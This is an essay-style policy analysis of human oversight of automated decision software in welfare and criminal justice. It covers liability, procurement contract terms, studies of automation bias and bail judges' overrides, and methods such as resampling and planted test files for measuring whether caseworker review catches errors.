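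This tendency is plausible, but "unavoidable" seems too strong. If the office keeps every question and answer, an investigator can change one answer, run the program again and see whether the refusal disappears. In simple cases, this can give the office both a clear explanation and a clear cause. It works badly when two answers produce an error only in combination, or when the software's own questions were misleading.

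Holding the person who takes the final action responsible can also be clear but wrong. A court can identify Anna from her name on the letter, but the system gave her no option that would have helped the painter. Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in which the software warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had allegedly been watching her phone, was held criminally liable, but the company was not.

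For cases where nobody can separate the causes, they suggest learning from English asbestos law. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, even if nobody could prove whose fibres had made the worker ill. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue, so that victims could claim full compensation from any one responsible employer. Parliament's rule seems the better model for benefits. The painter should be able to claim everything from the city, which can then argue with its supplier about who pays.

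### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain has moved away from the EU's version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to use solely automated decisions more widely if they inform people and let them contest the result with a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a British agency can't avoid the rules by adding an official who only clicks "confirm".

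A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave US federal agencies until April 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight, trained operators and a way to appeal. After that, agencies had to stop using any system that lacked them, unless a senior official granted a waiver. A companion memorandum covers purchasing. Neither applies to a state's own systems, such as Michigan's unemployment software, and a president can replace both without Congress's approval.

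From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. This disclosure requirement gives officials no new power over the software. The Robodebt commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024.

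### Testing a contract

Suppose that in January 2028 Anna's city buys a newly designed AI model that predicts whether people are entitled to rent assistance. Caseworkers may override any recommendation. But the contract makes all error rates the supplier's trade secret, and only the supplier may change the defaults. Under one default, the software recommends refusal when an applicant's tax record is missing.

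| Duty | Does the contract allow compliance? |
|---|---|
| Supplier states the accuracy found in tests and expected in use | No |
| Supplier states accuracy for particular groups "when appropriate" | No, if such figures are appropriate here |
| Operator can override an output | Yes |
| City monitors the system | Only with difficulty |
| City avoids solely automated decisions without a legal basis | Depends on how caseworkers use the recommendations |

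The first two duties come from the European Commission's *Article 13*, which lists what a supplier must tell its customers. The supplier could meet the first by disclosing that the model was right in 97 percent of 10,000 test cases. But if 150 of the 300 errors concerned the 1,000 self-employed applicants in the test, the model was wrong about 15 percent of that group and fewer than 2 percent of everyone else. The city would want to know this before giving Anna the painter's file, so it shouldn't rely on the supplier to decide when such figures are "appropriate".

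Article 13 also doesn't expressly require the supplier to report error rates once the system is running. A practical reason is that the supplier doesn't know which refusals were wrong. The city has to find out by checking cases, which requires having each recommendation in a form it can analyse.

The ban on changing defaults is harder to challenge, because the Act gives the operator power over outputs but doesn't mention defaults. Suppose the model wrongly recommends 200 refusals in a year, 150 of them because a tax record was missing, and caseworkers catch 40 percent. They correct 80, and 120 people are wrongly refused money. If the city could prevent those 150 errors by making the software ask for other evidence when a record is missing, caseworkers would catch 20 of the remaining 50, and only 30 people would be wrongly refused. Under the contract, Anna can correct these errors one at a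 time but can't change the default that causes them.

The supplier has a fair reason to restrict changes. If the city made a change that nobody had assessed, the model might become less accurate, and the city might become legally responsible as its provider. But the Act lets a supplier plan certain changes in advance and include them in its original assessment. The city and supplier could therefore agree on a list of defaults, such as what happens when a record is missing, and a tested range of settings for each.

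Before signing, the city should ask for at least these terms:

- test results for the groups that matter in its own population, with the number of cases behind each figure
- a usable copy of every output, the data behind it and any override
- permission to change the listed defaults within the tested range, and to switch off a faulty rule immediately
- a deadline by which the supplier must correct an error that the city has demonstrated, with no extra fee if the supplier caused it
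- the right to let outside auditors test the system and publish their findings

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, so a city need not draft everything itself. A supplier may still refuse the clauses or raise its price if the city is small. The city will have a better chance of getting them accepted if it buys together with other municipalities and negotiates before its old system is due to be switched off.

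## Measuring whether frontline review works

Suppose Anna's city gets every contract term it asked for. Her screen shows the painter's income and the year it comes from, she can change the result, and she has twenty minutes for a doubtful file. She could still judge badly, for instance by approving people who tell a good story and refusing people who annoy her. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, concludes that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. If that holds for caseworkers, giving Anna more discretion may lead to more mistakes.

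### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Green gives the most thorough version of this objection. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern disputed risk scores for courts and child protection. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but it broadly means that an official can disagree with the software, understand it and consider other information.

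Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. He also cites experiments in which people rejected good recommendations and accepted bad ones, and in which explanations made them trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

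He also argues that oversight rules make bad software look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

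Green finds a similar contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. This is a good criticism of the ruling, though it doesn't apply to every rule that leaves the decision to a person, because a score can change some decisions without settling all of them.

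The argument about legitimacy seems stronger than the one about ability. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those people to check the predictions. This is hard for a judge who has to guess whether a defendant will return to court. Anna's task is easier because she only has to know that the painter's largest customer went bankrupt, not predict better than the software. Green himself notes that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores.

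### Making the agency justify the tool first

Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that an agency justify the software in writing before using it, and that the public or an elected body then approve or reject it. The agency first has to rule out uses that would be wrong even if the software were perfectly accurate. Green gives facial recognition by the police as an example. For other uses, he recommends different roles for software depending on how far anyone can trust it and how much discretion the decision needs:

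| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy software** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

As with the Australian welfare rules, it makes sense to apply this table to single rules, because one benefit can contain several kinds.

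Before an agency has people and software work together, it also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on officials. None of the policies he examined required such a test.

For the public decision, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They have to publish a report on it, which the council discusses at an open meeting. This moves responsibility from frontline staff to the people who choose the software. But a vote can't establish whether the software is accurate. In 2013, when Dutch politicians were demanding tougher checks on benefits, they would quite possibly have approved the model that Toeslagen used.

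### Do officials trust the software or themselves?

A test before launch can show that people reviewed badly, but not why. They may have been careless or prejudiced, or may have lacked the facts, time or power to do better. The same question applies to the published experiments.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, people followed predictions of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice that fits what people already believe *selective adherence*. They didn't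 find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These participants could see the contradicting evidence and were free to use it, so the results reflect how people make decisions more than the effects of a badly designed screen. However, they couldn't phone the school or meet the teacher, as a real official might.

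In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three invented crime reports (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and, for each one, had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would normally prefer. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, officers expect the suspects to be in a fast car on the motorway.

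Officers rated the trustworthiness of recommendations that matched their professional judgment at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of other recommendations at about 4.9. A short explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, but this may be too harsh. The officers had full power to choose, but all they knew about the crime came from a short description and a map, so it was reasonable to trust a surprising recommendation a little less. The experiment does show that advice and a brief explanation rarely change judgements based on experience. But because the crimes were invented, nobody can say which choices were mistakes, or whether officers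 would catch a wrong recommendation.

Explanations also did little in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive policing experiment with retired officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures made the retired officers trust the system more but didn't improve their decisions.

People's background may matter more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. It attributes this partly to training, but the academy also selects its students, so a simple comparison can't separate the effects of training and selection. The paper also warns of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is good. Training people to be less gullible won't necessarily make them better at accepting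 correct advice.

### Judges who override a risk score

Decisions in real cases are better evidence than decisions in invented ones. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city. An algorithm scored how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18 percent of cases.

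A judge who releases very few people will usually see little misconduct among them, even if her judgment is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices led to worse results than the algorithm's would have.

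Some of the algorithm's 80 were in jail because the judge had detained them, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which allowed the researchers to estimate how all low-scoring defendants would behave.

They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override.

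The judges had all the power they needed but little information. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The hearing was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who listened to the defendant before deciding might have learned something that wasn't in the algorithm's data, so the judges' poor average may be partly due to this procedure.

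All the judges worked under the same procedure, so it can't explain why some did so much better than others. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants, although the arrest had no bearing on those defendants. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

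A benefits office shouldn't assume that 90 percent of its caseworkers are worse than its software. Bail judges in this city had one legal aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct, and the algorithm's predictions directly served that aim. But Anna has to apply a statute with exceptions, and her software predicts nothing about bankrupt customers.

Another bail study shows that a small design change can have a large effect. Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of lenient bail made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to grant it. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the risk predictions themselves hadn't changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm. If so, training judges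 to read risk scores more carefully would not remove the effect.

### Reviewers whose pay depended on something else

The EU's Joint Research Centre found in an experiment that professionals followed a fair AI system no more than a discriminatory one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The 1,411 participants worked in recruitment and banking in Italy and Germany, and each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. One group of professionals had an AI system that took gender and nationality into account when it graded applicants, another had a system that didn't, and a third had no AI.

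Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory system it turned into a preference for men. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

Participants could choose freely, and the researchers told them that relying on the discriminatory system might lead them to discriminate. But their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed, and most of them would have earned more by following either system completely. They earned nothing for being fair and didn't learn whether their choices had been good. The experiment therefore tests what people do when their own goal conflicts with the goal of oversight, a quite realistic situation for a caseworker with a daily quota of files.

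Participants didn't follow either system very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little more than chance. So treating both systems alike doesn't mean they obeyed a discriminatory system. Gaudeul and colleagues think participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences.

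In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on their decisions. An office could provide both before concluding that its staff can't review the AI's output.

### Why the override rate proves little

The only figure many agencies have about their reviewers is how often they override the software. According to Green, some European and British guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A very low override rate, like that of the Polish clerks, is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether review works.

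Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs in a year, of which 500 are wrong. Officials override 100 outputs, correcting 70 errors and replacing 30 correct results with wrong ones. They have caught 14 percent of the original errors and created 30 new ones, which leaves 430 + 30 = 460 people with a wrong decision.

Two other offices could report exactly the same override rate of 1 percent:

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions after review |
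|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 100 | 70 | 460 |
| Second | 500 | 100 | 20 | 560 |
| Third | 80 | 100 | 75 | 30 |

If a system produces E wrong outputs and officials override O outputs, R of them correctly, then review removes R errors and adds O − R new ones, leaving E + O − 2R wrong decisions. When every decision is either right or wrong, review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the second office, the city would have made fewer wrong decisions without review.

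Review can reduce harm even when it adds errors. If officials can only turn refusals into approvals, and a wrongful refusal does five units of harm and a wrongful payment does one, the second office's 20 good overrides prevent 100 units of harm and its 80 bad ones cause 80. In that case, review is worthwhile even though four out of five overrides are wrong.

The bail cases confirm that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. The better judges and the weaker ones overrode the algorithm about equally often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, also found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain people much more often just before the vote. The judges' override rate changed, but defendants' misconduct hardly did. This is a little surprising, because De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research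 in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias. Voters may be the wrong people to hold judges accountable, since they mostly hear about defendants who commit crimes after release.

An official's agreement with an automated system can also mislead. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. The record of such a hearing would show the judge agreeing with the score, even if she had already made up her mind.

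### Deciding a random sample again

The most useful check is to have someone decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. If the new decision differs from the old one, a third person compares them without knowing which is which.

Suppose the office does this for 400 cases and finds 20 wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a margin of about 2 percentage points either way, or roughly 300 to 700 errors in 10,000 decisions. At 20 minutes a case, the first round of checking takes about 133 hours, or just under four weeks for one person. A check of this size would have been enough to replace the statement by Avola's users in the Dutch city that errors were too marginal to count with an estimate of the error rate.

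The same sample says much less about the reviewers. If it contains 20 wrong outputs and officials caught 3 of them, the true share they catch could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. The office gets a better answer by checking all 100 overrides and a random 400 of the 9,900 outputs that officials accepted:

1. The checkers find that 70 of the 100 overrides were right.
2. They find 17 errors among the 400 accepted outputs, or 4.25 percent.
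3. The office estimates that about 421 of the 9,900 accepted outputs were wrong.
4. Officials therefore caught about 70 of 491 errors, or 14 percent.

Allowing for sampling error, staff probably catch between about 10 and 24 percent of errors. The estimate is still imprecise, but the office can now be fairly sure that its staff miss most errors.

A checker also needs better information than the first official had. If she reads only the painter's old tax record, she will refuse him again, and the office will count the first refusal as correct. For at least some of the sample, she should phone the applicant or ask for recent documents, because a refused applicant can't show that the decision was wrong unless somebody contacts him. The bail researchers faced a related problem, since a defendant in jail can't show that he would have returned to court.

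Officials can also disagree without either being wrong, especially when a rule uses the word "may". Before judging anyone, the office could have two checkers separately decide the same 100 files. If the checkers disagree on 8, the office shouldn't treat every difference between Anna and a checker as her mistake.

Assigning files to caseworkers at random costs almost nothing and makes comparisons fairer, because no one caseworker gets all the self-employed applicants. But rankings of individual caseworkers may still be unreliable. Even with about 610 cases per judge in the bail study, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates generally too imprecise to measure an individual judge's performance reliably.

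### Planting files with known answers

A random sample contains few errors of any particular kind, so after launch the office should keep mixing in made-up files, such as the one for Leyla, whose partner had moved out. It should tell staff about this beforehand and make sure that no made-up applicant takes up a place or triggers a real payment.

Planted files can also help separate people from design. Suppose 40 caseworkers each receive five wrong outputs on the old screen and five on a new one that shows the decisive facts. Chance determines which files appear on which screen. These are possible results:

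| | Errors caught on the old screen | Errors caught on the new screen |
|---|---|---|
| The screen was the problem | 70 of 200 (35%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| The screen made little difference | 70 of 200 (35%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |

In the second case, the office can repeat the test with more time per file, and then with training. If neither helps, it has reason to doubt that its staff can do the job at all. The test also needs to include correct outputs, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

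A test that plants errors in case files has to resemble a normal day. If half the files contain errors, caseworkers will soon become suspicious and catch more than usual. They will also do better in a quiet training room than with fourteen files to close by 5 p.m. The office can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, so a good result doesn't show that staff will notice a new kind of fault. Five files are also far too few to judge one caseworker.

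### Learning from appeals and from reasons

The office can find appeals without spending extra, but people who appeal aren't typical, like those who asked for the Australian home-care reviews. Appeals also reveal almost no wrongful payments, because hardly anyone appeals against receiving money. A fall in appeals may mean decisions have improved or refusal letters have become harder to understand.

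The random sample can help the office interpret these figures. If checkers find 20 wrongful refusals and only two of those applicants had appealed, appeals probably reveal about a tenth of such errors. The office can also see which applicants don't appeal. If none of the applicants who read Dutch poorly had appealed, it should pay someone to explain the letters to them rather than treat its low appeal rate as a success.

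Appeals are more useful for discovering what goes wrong than for counting how often, and the same is true of the reasons officials give for an override. Suppose the office sorts its 100 overrides by reason and has checkers assess them:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Found to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Income has changed since last year | 45 | 42 |
| Wrong or outdated address | 25 | 21 |
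| Applicant seems trustworthy or untrustworthy | 30 | 7 |

Designers can use the first row to improve the software. If officials keep correcting the same outdated figure, the software should ask applicants about it, because staff will have missed many similar cases. Caseworkers evidently judge character less well than they think, as the last row shows. Showing them the table would give them the feedback that the professionals in the European experiment asked for. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

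The office should also compare overrides across groups. If officials reverse 6 percent of refusals for applicants born in the Netherlands but 2 percent for those born abroad, they may be practising selective adherence, or the software may make more mistakes about the first group. The office can find out which explanation is right by checking a sample of refusals that officials accepted from both groups.

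### When to redesign or withdraw the system

The agency should decide before launch how it will respond to bad results, because after launch the people who chose the software will find reasons to wait for more data.

| What the checks show | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Officials miss most errors, but catch them in tests with more facts or time | Change the screen or the workload |
| Most overrides for one reason are wrong | Give clearer guidance, and ask for a second opinion on that reason |
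| Errors cluster around one rule or data source | Switch off that rule until developers have fixed it |
| Officials miss planted errors even with facts, time and training | Stop counting their review as a safeguard |
| Officials do better without the software | Withdraw it |

If review is no longer a safeguard, the agency has to ask whether it would use the software with no official involved. In the first office, removing the caseworkers would mean 500 wrong decisions a year instead of 460. If a city finds 500 unacceptable, it can hardly justify the system on the grounds that caseworkers prevent 40 of them.

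Whether to withdraw the software also depends on how often caseworkers made errors without it. If they used to get 800 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the software is a clear improvement, even if the review is poor. If they got 300 wrong, it has made things worse, unless the new errors are much less harmful. The office can measure the old error rate by re-deciding a sample of earlier files before launch. A sample of 400 files from each period would be too small to distinguish 3 percent from 4.6 percent reliably, and the office would need about 2,000 from each.

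The city council should set the highest acceptable error rate, preferably with separate limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. It must also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose it allows 5 percent of refusals to be wrong, and checkers find 16 errors in a sample of 400 refusals. The estimated error rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could be about 6 percent. For a benefit that keeps people in their homes, it would be sensible to send refusals back to caseworkers until a larger sample shows that the software meets the limit.

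An office can re-decide random files only if it still has caseworkers who can decide a claim without the software. Michigan had let hundreds of staff go before its system started. Re-deciding files also gives officials regular practice. Anna could spend one afternoon a month on it, working from the documents alone.
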